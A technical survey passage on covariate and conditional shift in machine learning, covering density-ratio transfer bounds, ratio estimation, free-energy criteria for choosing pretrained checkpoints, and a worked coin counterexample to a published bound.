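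Suppose the target inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, while the source density is a·x^(a−1), which vanishes at 0 when a > 1. Then γ = a − 1. Suppose also that there are n labelled source examples and m labelled target examples, and that the true function has smoothness β (for β = 1, its slope is limited). Zhou and Yang (2025), in *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation*, translate the earlier result to this pair as an error of order

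(n^((2β+1)/(2β+a)) + m)^(−2β/(2β+1)).

The sum in brackets is an effective number of target examples. With β = 1 and a = 4, 10,000 source examples are worth about 100 target examples. In 2022, Pathak and colleagues sharpened this for regression by replacing 2β + a with 2β + a − 1, which raises the figure to about 250. Under both formulas, the combined data achieve no better rate than the more useful of the two samples alone.

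Zhou and Yang worked out the exact rate for this particular pair instead of the worst case over a class of pairs. If a is at most 2 + 1/(2β), the error is of order (n + m)^(−2β/(2β+1)), so a source example is worth as much as a target example up to a constant. For β = 1 the threshold is 2.5. M is infinite for any a above 1 and V² for any a of at least 2, so neither quantity reveals how well the source does here. If a is above the threshold, the error depends on the size of the target sample:

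- n^(−(2β+1)/(2β+a)) if m is below about n^((2β+1)/(2β+a));
- (m/n)^(1/(a−1)) × m^(−2β/(2β+1)) if m is between that value and n;
- m^(−2β/(2β+1)) if m is above n.

For β = 1, a = 4 and 10,000 source examples, the rates give these errors, with all constants set to 1:

| Labelled target examples | Target alone | Source alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0046 |
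| 10,000 | 0.0022 | 0.010 | 0.0022 |

With 1,000 target examples, the combined error is less than half of what either sample achieves alone. The source examples determine the function over most of the interval, and the target examples fill in the region near 0 where the source has almost nothing. To benefit, the method has to average over a wider window near 0 than elsewhere. Zhou and Yang choose the window t(x) at each input so that

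t^(2β) = 1 / (n × source probability within t of x + m × target probability within t of x),

which balances bias against noise point by point. Their simulations matched the predicted growth of the gain. It is slow, however. For a = 4 and β = 0.5, the predicted gain in the more favourable regime rises by only about 25% as n goes from 3,000 to 100,000.

Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, extends this to inputs without a finite range, for which transfer exponents can be infinite. The theory uses the average of p₀(x)^(−g) over target inputs, which is large if the target often falls where the source is thin. Let γ* be the point beyond which this average becomes infinite as g increases, and let s* be the same quantity with the target density in place of p₀. With d inputs and r = 2β/(2β+d), the source alone gives an error of about n^(−min(γ*,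 r)) and the target alone gives m^(−min(s*, r)), up to logarithms. Combining them gives a faster rate only if r lies between γ* and s* and m lies between n and n^(γ*/s*). The rate is then

n^(−γ*(r−s*)/(γ*−s*)) × m^(−s*(γ*−r)/(γ*−s*)).

For example, if both input distributions are exponential and the source density decays twice as fast as the target's, then γ* = 1/2 and s* = 1. With one input and β = 1, the combined error is n^(−1/3) m^(−1/3) for m between √n and n, the same as in the table. The method that achieves these rates averages over nearest neighbours and needs β as an input, but not γ* or s*. The theory doesn't cover Gaussian inputs because it requires the probability of a small ball to be proportional to the density at its centre, and Gaussian tails fall too quickly for that.

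Sometimes there is no density ratio at all. One person's handwriting may occupy a thin surface inside the space of all images, and a broad image collection then assigns that surface probability zero. Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, show that the source still helps. If the target lies on a surface of dimension d inside a space of dimension D, the effective number of target examples is

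n^((2β+d)/(2β+D)) + m.

With β = 2, d = 2 and D = 10, a million source examples are worth about 370 target examples. The same rate holds if the target lies near the surface rather than on it, as long as its distance from the surface is small compared with (effective number)^(−1/(2β+d)). At larger distances, the rate also depends on the distance.

### When the ratio is unknown

In practice the analyst has to estimate the ratio from source and target inputs. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing them works badly, because a small error in a small source density becomes a large error in the ratio. Feng and Tian also note that each density may be rough and depend on every input variable even when the ratio is smooth and depends on only one.

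The domain classifier described earlier avoids this problem, and so do methods that fit the ratio directly. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, write the estimate r̂(x) as a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on target inputs, with non-negative coefficients. They maximise the average of log r̂ over the target inputs, subject to r̂ averaging 1 over the source inputs. This brings r̂(x)p₀(x) as close as possible to the target density in KL divergence, and the problem has a single best solution. An alternative minimises

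½ × (source average of r̂²) − (target average of r̂),

which equals half the mean squared error of r̂ over the source, up to a constant. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, use this version because it reduces to solving linear equations.

Both methods have settings, such as the width of the bumps, that weighted cross-validation can't choose because its score uses weights from the estimate being tested. Sugiyama and colleagues instead hold out some target inputs and choose the width with the highest average log r̂ on them.

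Errors in the ratio can raise the target loss. In Feng and Tian's bound, the weighted fit's target loss exceeds the best available by at most a sampling term plus 2C × (average absolute error of the weights), where C is the largest possible loss. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, an average error of 0.1 in the weights can add up to 0.2. They call the bound loose, but the second term shrinks slowly. For a simple ratio estimate that counts neighbours, it falls like N^(−1/(2+d)), ignoring logarithms, when the ratio has a limited slope. Here N is the size of the smaller sample and d is the number of inputs. With N = 10,000, this rate is about 0.05 for one input and 0.46 for ten.

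Kato and colleagues reduce this dependence by also fitting a flexible prediction f̂ of the outcome. To train a simple model g, they minimise

(1/n) Σ r̂(xᵢ) [(yᵢ − g(xᵢ))² − (f̂(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²] + (1/m) Σ (f̂(x̃ⱼ) − g(x̃ⱼ))²,

where the x̃ⱼ are m unlabelled target inputs. If r̂ is right, the two terms with f̂ cancel on average and leave the ordinary weighted loss. If f̂ is right, the square bracket averages to the noise variance, which doesn't depend on g, so errors in r̂ don't matter. They fit r̂ and f̂ on one half of the data and evaluate the sum on the other half, then swap the halves. The correction is most useful when the analyst needs a simple g, for example to interpret its coefficients. Someone who trusted f̂ could use it for predictions directly.

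Nearest-neighbour matching can also estimate the target loss, without a density ratio. Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, gives each target input the observed value, such as the loss, of its nearest source example and averages over the target. If the expected loss changes with x at a limited rate, the squared error of the estimate is at most of order 1/m + 1/n + (1/n)^(min(1, 2/d)). When d = 10, the last term falls only like n^(−1/5). The method has almost nothing to tune, but poor overlap still limits it. The simplest version of the theorem requires V² to be finite, along with a similar condition on the source density.

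### Why ratios become extreme with many inputs

When inputs are independent, the density ratio is the product of the individual inputs' ratios, so M and V² multiply across inputs. With ten independent copies of the Gaussian pair, M is about 5,400 and V² is about 260, so 1,000 weighted examples are worth fewer than four. With twenty copies, V² is about 68,000, so a million weighted examples are worth about fifteen.

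Small shifts add up in the same way. If each of 1,000 independent inputs has variance 1 and its mean moves by 0.1, V² is exp(1000 × 0.01), about 22,000, even though the change in any one input is hard to see. If only one input shifts, the ratio depends on that input alone, and the weights stay moderate as long as the estimation method identifies that input.

An extreme ratio doesn't by itself mean the model will transfer badly. In the earlier regression with 100 inputs, the shift only doubled the error of the unweighted fit, even though V² is exp(100) and M is infinite. Weighting would be useless there, and K¹ ≤ M × K⁰ puts no limit on K¹.

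## Choosing a pretrained checkpoint with source data alone

The bound K¹ ≤ M × K⁰ limits the target loss of a single model. Someone who has pretrained a network usually has many checkpoints to choose from, saved at different steps and from runs with different settings, and may have to release one before anyone knows the target task. A low source loss matters, but because the user will fine-tune the weights, it also matters how easily fine-tuning can find good target weights near the checkpoint. Munn and Wei propose a score that combines the two and that, under some assumptions, needs no target data.

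### How many good weights lie nearby

Munn and Wei split a network's weights w into a backbone θ, which turns an input into features, and a head v, a linear layer that turns the features into outputs. Around a checkpoint w* = (v*, θ*), they hold the head fixed and consider every backbone within a small distance of θ*. For m target examples, the local marginal likelihood is

Z¹ = ∫ exp(−m K¹(w)) φ(w) dw, over w = (v*, θ) with ‖θ − θ*‖² ≤ 1/γ.

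Here φ is the prior and γ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The integral is large when many nearby backbones have a low target loss. Its negative logarithm is the target free energy F¹, and a checkpoint with a lower F¹ should be easier to adapt. For large m,

F¹ ≈ m K¹(w₁) + λ¹ log m,

where w₁ is the setting in the neighbourhood with the lowest target loss and λ¹ is the local learning coefficient for the target.

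The logarithm comes from the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within about 1/m of the lowest value. The factor exp(−mK¹) is close to its maximum only at these settings, so the integral is roughly exp(−mK¹(w₁)) times their volume. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) define λ by how fast this volume shrinks as the tolerance ε decreases. The volume is proportional to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor, the negative logarithm of the volume at ε = 1/m is λ log m plus a constant.

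For a single weight with loss w², the settings within ε of the minimum form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = ½. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ = ¼. A model with d parameters that all affect the predictions has λ = d/2. The weights of a neural network can move in many directions without changing the function, so λ can be much lower than half the number of weights.

### Replacing the target loss with a bound

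Both terms of F¹ depend on the target. Under covariate shift, Munn and Wei replace them with source quantities using three inequalities:

- K¹(w₁) ≤ K¹(w*), because w₁ is the best setting in a neighbourhood that includes w*;
- K¹(w*) ≤ M K⁰(w*), the density-ratio bound from the previous section;
- λ¹ ≤ λ⁰, which they assume.

Multiplying the loss terms by m and adding the complexity terms gives

m K¹(w₁) + λ¹ log m ≤ m M K⁰(w*) + λ⁰ log m.

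The selected checkpoint is the one with the lowest right-hand side in the proposition. If p(y|x) also changes, the proposition gains an extra term, which the next section covers. In the theory, a checkpoint is a local minimum of K⁰, the loss on fresh source data, but real checkpoints come from minimising the training loss.

The third inequality often follows from the second. Suppose the checkpoint fits the source perfectly, so that K⁰(w*) = 0. Every nearby setting with source loss below ε then has target loss below Mε, so the volume of nearby settings with target loss below Mε is at least the volume with source loss below ε. That can hold for every small ε only if λ¹ ≤ λ⁰. The two can differ, although Munn and Wei state that covariate shift makes them equal. For example, if a model has a separate readmission rate for each of two age groups and the target hospital treats only younger patients,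 λ⁰ is 1 and λ¹ is ½.

The argument fails if K⁰(w*) > 0. Suppose the loss is 1 + w² on half of the source inputs and 1 − w² + w⁴ on the other half. The source average is 1 + w⁴/2, so λ⁰ = ¼. If three quarters of the target inputs are of the first kind, the target average is 1 + w²/2 + w⁴/4 and λ¹ = ½, even though M is only 1.5. Exact cancellation of the w² terms is probably rare, but λ¹ ≤ λ⁰ is still a separate assumption for any checkpoint with a nonzero loss.

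Two invented checkpoints illustrate the trade-off. Checkpoint A has K⁰ = 0.010 and λ = 60, and checkpoint B has K⁰ = 0.020 and λ = 40. For the Gaussian pair, M is 2.36, and the scores are:

| Target examples, m | Score of A | Score of B | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 194 | 130 | B |
| 1,000 | 438 | 324 | B |
| 10,000 | 789 | 841 | A |
| 100,000 | 3,053 | 5,186 | A |

B has the lower score as long as

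m / log m < (60 − 40) / (M × 0.010) = 2,000/M,

which means up to about 7,560 target examples for M = 2.36 and about 1,460 for M = 10. Someone who expects users to fine-tune on a few hundred examples should therefore release the simpler checkpoint, and someone who expects them to use a hundred thousand should release the one with the lower source loss. The score contains the number of target examples, not the number of gradient steps, so "short" fine-tuning here means fine-tuning on little data.

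The score isn't quite a source-only criterion, because it includes M and m. The developer can leave them out only when the candidates have equal source losses, since the ranking then depends only on λ⁰. Otherwise, the developer has to guess the product of M and m/log m.

### When the ranking can be wrong

An upper bound can rank two checkpoints in the wrong order. At the two hospitals with different age mixes, older patients are 20% of the source and 60% of the target, so M is 3. Suppose one checkpoint errs only on younger patients, with a KL divergence of 0.010 in that group, and another errs only on older patients, with a KL divergence of 0.025 in that group.

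| Checkpoint errs on | K⁰ | Bound M × K⁰ | K¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| Older patients | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

If the complexities are equal, the second checkpoint scores better, but its target loss before fine-tuning is nearly four times higher. Someone who knows the density ratio well enough to compute M could avoid choosing the wrong checkpoint by weighting the source losses by that ratio, which gives K¹ itself.

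With M = 2.36, B's target loss is at most 0.047 and A's is at least 0. If the complexities carry over to the target, B therefore has the lower target free energy for any m up to about 3,450, and the score ranks the two correctly. Between 3,450 and 7,560 examples, the score still ranks B first, but A may be better. Above 7,560 it ranks A first, but B may be better however large m is, because the Gaussian density ratio falls to zero in the tails and so K¹ has no positive lower limit.

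Munn and Wei observe that a larger M shrinks the range in which a checkpoint with a higher source loss can score better. The criterion therefore puts more weight on source loss when the target is very different from the source, which is odd because source loss is a worse guide to a distant target than to a near one. The extra weight arises because the bound grows with M, whether or not the actual target loss does. Since m/log m is never below 2.7, A has the lower score at every m once M exceeds about 730. Ten independent copies of the Gaussian pair already have an M of about 5,400. With many shifted inputs, applying the formula literally would usually mean choosing the checkpoint with the lowest source loss.

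The first inequality, K¹(w₁) ≤ K¹(w*), discards whatever fine-tuning gains. *Rethinking How to Leverage Cheap Physics for Data-Efficient Neural Operators* (2026) includes a small test of how much that matters. Its networks learn to solve the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, by pretraining on the equation itself and then fine-tuning on 10,000 solved examples. The checkpoint from epoch 40 had the lowest error before fine-tuning (9.9%), but the one from epoch 30 had the lowest error afterwards (2.06%, compared with 2.24% for epoch 40). That gap is well within the variation between runs. The epoch-10 checkpoint had the highest average error before fine-tuning but a lower error afterwards than those from epochs 5 and 20. However, the three checkpoints with the lowest errors before fine-tuning also had the lowest errors after it, so the initial error was a useful guide.

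### Estimating the free energy by sampling

Nobody can compute the integral directly for a network with millions of weights, so Munn and Wei estimate it with WBIC, which Watanabe introduced in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012). The older Bayesian information criterion adds (d/2) log n to the total training loss on n examples, which is the wrong penalty for models such as neural networks, where many parameter settings give the same predictions.

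Write L_n(w) for the average log loss on n source examples, and define

F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβ L_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

F(1) is the free energy and F(0) is 0. The derivative of F at β is the average of nL_n(w) over a flattened posterior, in which the likelihood has exponent β. The free energy is therefore the average of these derivatives as β goes from 0 to 1. Watanabe proved that a single value of β gives the free energy exactly, and that this value approaches 1/log n as n grows. So one run of sampling at β = 1/log n is enough:

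WBIC = average of nL_n(w) over the posterior with β = 1/log n.

The flattened posterior spreads around a minimum with learning coefficient λ, so the total loss is on average about λ/β above its value at the minimum. At β = 1/log n, this excess is λ log n, the complexity term. Dividing the excess by log n gives an estimate of λ.

WBIC also has errors beyond its two leading terms. Its random error has a standard deviation of up to about √(λ log n / 2) when the model can represent the truth, or about 18 for λ = 60 and 38,400 examples. Sampling variation would not hide the gap of 211 between A and B in the complexity term, but it could hide the difference between λ = 60 and λ = 58. WBIC misses a term of order log log n in the free energy when several directions in weight space tie for the lowest λ, as the expansions in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*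 (2019) show. With 38,400 examples, each extra tie adds only about 2.4. A more serious problem is that Watanabe's proof assumes a condition that can fail when a model is misspecified and has many equivalent settings. Large networks often have many equivalent settings, and nobody can be sure they are well-specified.

For the local version, Lau and colleagues add a Gaussian pull towards the checkpoint and sample with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step follows the gradient on a small batch, moves slightly back towards the checkpoint and adds random noise. The estimates were accurate for models of up to 100 million parameters in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units and whose exact λ is known. The true λ is unknown for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, so they use those estimates only to compare models trained in similar ways.

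Munn and Wei took 3,000 sampling steps with batches of 2,048 images for each estimate of the free energy. In the runs that varied the learning rate, they made an estimate every 2,000 training steps, so the estimates took about six times as many image passes as the training itself. They call the computation challenging for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, and suggest adjusting training settings known to lower the free energy instead of measuring it.

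The short chains also affect what the estimate measures. With their step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 38,400 source images, a rough calculation from the update rule in Lau and colleagues gives the excess loss from one direction as

(log n / 2) × (1 − e^(−2.2h))

at the end of the chain, where h is the curvature of the average loss in that direction. A direction with h = 10 contributes its full share, one with h = 1 contributes 89%, and one with h = 0.01 contributes 2%, because the sampler has no time to spread out along it. In theory λ does not depend on the size of the curvature, so a fully converged chain would give all three the same contribution. The practical estimate is therefore partly a measure of flatness.

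### What the experiments found

For the main experiment, Munn and Wei used CIFAR-FS, which splits the classes of the CIFAR-100 image dataset into groups. They pretrained ResNet-18 on 64 classes, attached a randomly initialised head, and fine-tuned on 20 other classes. Fine-tuning took 100 steps, with a smaller learning rate for the backbone than for the head. One version used 80% of the images in all 20 classes. In the five-shot version, each task had five classes with five training images each, and they averaged accuracy over 100 tasks.

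They varied the learning rate (six values), batch size (six) and momentum (five), one at a time, and trained each of the 17 configurations with five random seeds. They then correlated the 85 checkpoints' accuracy after fine-tuning with three scores from the source data. Geometric complexity measures how sharply the learned features change with the input, and neural collapse measures how tightly the features of each class cluster.

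| Score on the source | Correlation with accuracy, all 20 classes | Correlation with accuracy, five-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Geometric complexity | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Neural collapse | −0.63 | −0.19 |

Lower free energy went with higher accuracy in both versions. Free energy correlated with accuracy much more strongly than geometric complexity did in the five-shot version, but only slightly more strongly in the other. The five seeds of each configuration resemble one another, so it is safer to count 17 independent points than 85. The 95% interval for the correlation of −0.82 is then about −0.93 to −0.56, which easily includes −0.77.

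Training loss barely distinguished the checkpoints because it fell to a similar value in most runs. Munn and Wei repeated the experiment with VGG-16, an older and simpler image network, on mini-ImageNet, a photograph dataset that also has separate source and target classes. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum again gave lower free energy and higher accuracy after fine-tuning. They plot these results but don't report correlation coefficients for them.

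These correlations do not separate the effect of free energy from the effects of the training settings that changed it. A larger learning rate may lower the free energy and improve transfer through different mechanisms. Lau and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the same three changes lowered λ and raised accuracy on new images from the same distribution, even though most of the runs had reached zero training loss. The better checkpoints in the transfer experiment may therefore have been better source classifiers. Testing this would require comparing free energy with accuracy on held-out source images, which most developers already check, but the experiment used training loss as the baseline.

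The same finding weakens their reason for leaving M and m out of the estimate. The experiments replaced m M K⁰ + λ⁰ log m with nL̂⁰ + λ⁰ log n, where L̂⁰ is the source training loss. Both give the same ranking if the checkpoints have equal losses on new source data, but the plots show only that the training losses are similar. If the K⁰ values differed, using this score amounted to assuming a particular M, about 3.5 for the version with 9,600 target images and about 470 for the five-shot tasks with 25 images. The score would rank checkpoint A above B however little target data the user had.

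### Outside the theorem

M was infinite in these experiments because none of the 20 target classes is among the 64 source classes, so the target labels have zero probability in the source. Munn and Wei remark that the proposition is uninformative for this reason if the source has only horses and the target only cars. They respond by using sources with many more classes than the target, but M remains infinite because those sources still lack the target classes. The theory also keeps the head fixed at v*, whereas the experiments replace it. The correlations are therefore evidence for free energy as a rule of thumb, but not for or against the inequality.

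Its link to test error is also indirect. Munn and Wei consider a user who samples weights near the checkpoint from a posterior on m target examples and averages the predictions. That user's expected test loss is approximately

K¹(w₁) + λ¹/m.

Dividing the free energy by m gives K¹(w₁) + λ¹ (log m)/m, which exceeds this test loss whenever m is at least 3, so minimising the free energy minimises an upper bound on the test loss. If the user draws a single set of weights instead of averaging, the test loss gains another positive term that the criterion does not control. Ordinary fine-tuning produces a single set of weights, and Munn and Wei list the lack of a link between the criterion and fine-tuning performance as a limitation.

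Even for the Bayesian user, the free energy weights complexity log m times as heavily as the test loss does. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) gives both expansions. The difference arises because a marginal likelihood is a product of successive predictions, each made from the examples before it. The loss on the i-th prediction is about λ/i higher than under the best parameter setting, and these excesses add up to about λ log m. Once fine-tuning is finished, only the excess loss on the next prediction, about λ/m, matters.

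With M = 2.36 and the target losses at their upper limits, B has the lower expected test loss only up to about 850 target examples, though it has the lower free energy up to 7,560. At 3,000 examples, the expected test loss is 0.044 for A and 0.061 for B. A developer who cares about accuracy after fine-tuning and trusts the bound should therefore switch to A, the checkpoint with the lower source loss, at about 850 examples rather than 7,560.

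### What the leading terms leave out

The expansion keeps only the terms that dominate when m is large, but the criterion differs from plain source loss mainly when m is small. Five-shot fine-tuning has 25 examples, and log log 25 is 1.2 while log 25 is 3.2, so the dropped terms may not be negligible.

In *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error when Training and Test Distributions are Different*, Yamazaki, Kawanabe and colleagues (2007) analysed the error of Bayesian predictions when the test data follow a different distribution from the training data. They proved an upper bound on this error under very general conditions and found that lower-order terms, which can otherwise be ignored, become important when the distribution shifts. They also proposed a modified version of the free energy, or stochastic complexity, for choosing a model and its settings under a particular shift.

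The straight-line model from earlier shows how this can happen. The free energy of n source examples contains

(d/2) log n + ½ log det I_S,

where I_S is the source Fisher information. The second term does not grow with n, so an expansion in n drops it. Without a shift, the expected loss on the next example is the increase in free energy from adding it, and the first term alone gives the right answer, d/(2n). If the next example comes from the target, the increase becomes the earlier trace formula, Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(2n), which depends on the matrix in the dropped term and not just on d.

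For the line, λ is 1 in both directions, but the loss is four times higher going from the narrow Gaussian to the wide one than the other way. This calculation and the analysis by Yamazaki and colleagues concern a posterior applied to the target unchanged. Munn and Wei assume the user refits on target data, which makes the source's constant terms less important as m grows.

### Flatness and other predictors of transfer

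The dropped constant also includes the effect of flatness. If every parameter matters, all minima of a model have λ = d/2 and differ only in curvature. Suppose two checkpoints each have 120 effective parameters, so λ = 60 for both, and one is 100 times more sharply curved in every direction. Their free energies differ by ½ × 120 × log 100, about 276, but a criterion based on λ alone would not distinguish them. By comparison, reducing λ from 60 to 40 at 5,000 target examples lowers the free energy by only about 170.

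Some evidence supports flatness as a predictor of downstream accuracy. According to Munn and Wei's summary, *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie, Li and Ma, 2023) found that language models at flatter minima of the pretraining loss had higher accuracy on downstream tasks. The study measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the curvatures over all directions. It mostly used linear probing, which trains only a new head on frozen features, and reports an empirical relationship without a formal bound.

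A well-known weakness of the trace is that rescaling the weights can change it without changing the function. For a unit with output b × max(0, ax), the settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 define the same function. If the right output at x = 1 is 1, the trace with squared loss is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second. The learning coefficient is ½ for both, and Lau and colleagues prove that it does not change under any smooth, reversible change of variables. The free energy of a fixed-size neighbourhood does change. Munn and Wei argue that the normalisation layers and weight decay in most networks rule out such rescaling.

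*Local Redundancy* (2026) uses a newer score, not based on free energy, that measures how much capacity to adapt a network retains, and applies it to time-series forecasting. Over 120 seeds, choosing the checkpoint with the highest redundancy gave a lower average loss after fine-tuning than choosing the one with the lowest source validation loss. The checkpoints' ability to adapt kept changing after validation loss had stopped improving, which is a reason not to rely on source loss alone. Linear probing on the target did better still, but it requires target labels and a small training run for every checkpoint.

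Experiments with arithmetic networks suggest a limit on every source-only score. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), four networks learned modular addition under different training rules. Two reached a solution concentrated in part of the network, and two reached one spread across it. When fine-tuned on subtraction, the concentrated networks took 536 and 616 epochs on average to reach 90% accuracy, and the distributed ones took 1,408 and 1,572. A property of the source solution other than the training rule therefore predicted how quickly the network adapted, as a source-only score requires.

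The concentrated networks were the better starting points for subtraction, but on multiplication all four networks took between 1,800 and 2,020 epochs, compared with 1,200 for a network trained from scratch. A checkpoint's score computed from source data alone is the same for every target task, so it cannot distinguish these two cases. Anyone with even a few labelled target examples can run a short fine-tuning trial and compare it with training from scratch.

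## Why the guarantee fails when the relation of output to input changes

The checkpoint score rests on the bound K¹ ≤ M × K⁰, which assumes that p(y|x) is the same in source and target. Munn and Wei state a more general version without that assumption:

K¹(w) ≤ M × K⁰(w) + D, with D = ∫ r¹(x, y) log [ r¹(y|x) / r⁰(y|x) ] dx dy.

Here r⁰ and r¹ are the true source and target distributions, and M is the largest ratio of their joint densities. D is the KL divergence between the two true conditionals, averaged over target inputs, and it is zero under covariate shift. D does not depend on the weights, so it adds the same amount to every checkpoint's bound. Munn and Wei therefore drop it from the score, which suggests that conditional shift does not change the ranking of checkpoints. But the general inequality is false, as the coin example shows.

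### The coin as a counterexample

The coin lands heads with probability 0.5 in the source and 0.8 in the target. The ratio of target to source probability is 1.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails, so M = 1.6, and D = 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4 = 0.193. For a checkpoint that predicts heads with probability 0.4,

- K⁰ = 0.5 log(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.6) = 0.0204;
- K¹ = 0.8 log(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.6) = 0.335.

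The inequality puts K¹ at no more than 1.6 × 0.0204 + 0.193 = 0.225.

The error is in the last step of the proof. The earlier steps correctly write K¹ as D plus a source average of the density ratio times log(r⁰/p), where p is the model's probability for the outcome. Heads contributes 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.223 = 0.179 to that average, and tails contributes 0.5 × 0.4 × (−0.182) = −0.036, for a sum of 0.142. The last step replaces both ratios with M = 1.6, which leaves the heads term unchanged but makes the tails term −0.146. The supposed upper bound is therefore 0.033, which is below the actual sum.

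This step is valid under covariate shift because the ratio depends only on x, so it multiplies a KL divergence, which is never negative. Under conditional shift the ratio also depends on y, and some of the terms it multiplies are negative.

For a general prediction p, the coin's target loss exceeds the claimed bound by 0.6 log[2(1 − p)]. This is positive for p below 0.5 and negative for p above 0.5, so the inequality fails whenever the checkpoint's error is in the direction away from the target.

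The counterexample can also meet the proposition's other conditions. Let the model be p = 0.4 − w² with a single weight w, and take w = 0 as the checkpoint. Moving w in either direction lowers p, which raises both losses, so w = 0 is a local minimum of K⁰ and also the best nearby setting for the target. Both losses grow like w², so both learning coefficients are ½, and M is finite. The failure doesn't depend on misspecification, because the model p = 0.4 − w² + w⁴ can reach 0.5 and 0.8 and still has the same bad local minimum.

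One of Munn and Wei's illustrations has the same problem. The source and target outputs are Gaussian around the same function, with standard deviation σ₀ in the source and a smaller σ₁ in the target, and the model is given both values. Then M = σ₀/σ₁, but K¹ = M² × K⁰. With σ₀ = 2 and σ₁ = 1, D is 0.318, and the inequality fails once K⁰ exceeds 0.159.

### A bound that does hold

A small repair gives a valid bound:

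K¹ ≤ M × (K⁰ + √(K⁰/2)) + D.

The proof keeps only the positive part of the logarithm before bringing in M. Writing (a)₊ for the larger of a and 0,

K¹ − D = target average of log(r⁰/p) ≤ target average of (log(r⁰/p))₊ ≤ M × source average of (log(r⁰/p))₊.

The last average equals K⁰ plus the source average of (log(p/r⁰))₊, since the positive part of a number is the number plus its negative part. Because log t ≤ t − 1, the extra average is at most the source average of (p/r⁰ − 1)₊. At each input, the average of (p/r⁰ − 1)₊ over source outputs is the total variation distance between p and r⁰, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. The extra average is therefore at most √(K⁰/2), because the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average.

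For the coin the repaired bound is 1.6 × (0.0204 + 0.1010) + 0.193 = 0.387, safely above the true 0.335.

A better proof could not remove the square root from the bound. If the checkpoint predicts 0.5 − ε for a small ε, its source loss is about 2ε², but its target loss exceeds D by about 1.2ε. No fixed multiple of K⁰ can bound that excess for every small ε. Under conditional shift, a small source error in the wrong direction therefore raises the target loss much more than it could under covariate shift.

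### Rankings that reverse

| Predicted chance of heads | K⁰ | K¹ | M × K⁰ + D | Repaired bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.335 | 0.225 | 0.387 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.092 | 0.225 | 0.387 |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.550 | 1.084 |

The models that predict 0.4 and 0.6 have the same source loss, but one has more than three times the target loss of the other. The perfect source model's target loss is between theirs. The perfect target model has the highest source loss of the four, so either bound would rank it last. The repair therefore makes the inequality hold but doesn't correct the ranking. D has the same value in every row, but it isn't a fixed amount included in every checkpoint's target loss, since the model that predicts 0.6 has a target loss of less than half of D.

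The reversals shrink as the source loss falls. Applying the same proof steps to the negative part also gives K¹ ≥ D − M√(K⁰/2). With M = 1.6 and K⁰ = 0.0001, every checkpoint's target loss before fine-tuning is within about 0.012 of D.

Fine-tuning has a different problem, which persists even at zero source loss. Suppose two checkpoints both sit at w = 0, one in the model p = 0.5 + w and the other in p = 0.5 − w². Both predict the source perfectly. The second has a source learning coefficient of ¼, against ½ for the first, so it has the better source-only score. But the first can reach the target probability of 0.8, while the second can't go above 0.5. If the neighbourhood reaches w = 0.3, the leading terms of the target free energy with 100 target tosses are 2.3 for the first and 21.6 for the second. The second also breaks the assumption λ¹ ≤ λ⁰, since its target coefficient is ½. That assumption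 has much less support once p(y|x) changes.

### Bounds with a term for the change in labels

Learning theory had already put conditional shift into a term of its own. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, write f_S(x) and f_T(x) for the probability that the label is 1 in source and target. For any classifier they prove that

target error ≤ source error + d₁ + min(source average of |f_S − f_T|, target average of |f_S − f_T|),

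where d₁ is twice the total variation distance between the input distributions.

For the coin, d₁ is 0 and the last term is 0.3. A classifier that always answers "tails" is wrong on 50% of source tosses, so the bound is 80%, which is exactly its target error. A classifier that always answers "heads" has the same bound but a target error of 20%. The bound is correct for both classifiers but doesn't distinguish them. The absolute value measures how far the labels have moved, not in which direction, so the bound has to allow for the direction that is worse for the classifier.

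*Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions* (Feng and Tian, 2024) gives a short proof of a version with the total variation distance in place of d₁. For the Gaussian pair, that distance is about 0.39. With no conditional shift, this bound therefore allows a classifier with 1% source error to have a target error of up to 40%, while the density-ratio bound allows only 2.4%. For an accurate classifier, a bound that adds the shift is looser than the density-ratio bound when M is small, but it still limits the target error when M is infinite.

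Both terms can be too pessimistic because they ignore which classifiers the learner is considering. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues therefore also prove a bound for a fixed class of classifiers. This bound measures the shift in inputs only through sets on which two classifiers in the class disagree. It replaces the label term with the joint error J, the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves. The proof bounds the target error of h by the target error of the classifier that achieves J plus the rate at which h disagrees with that classifier.

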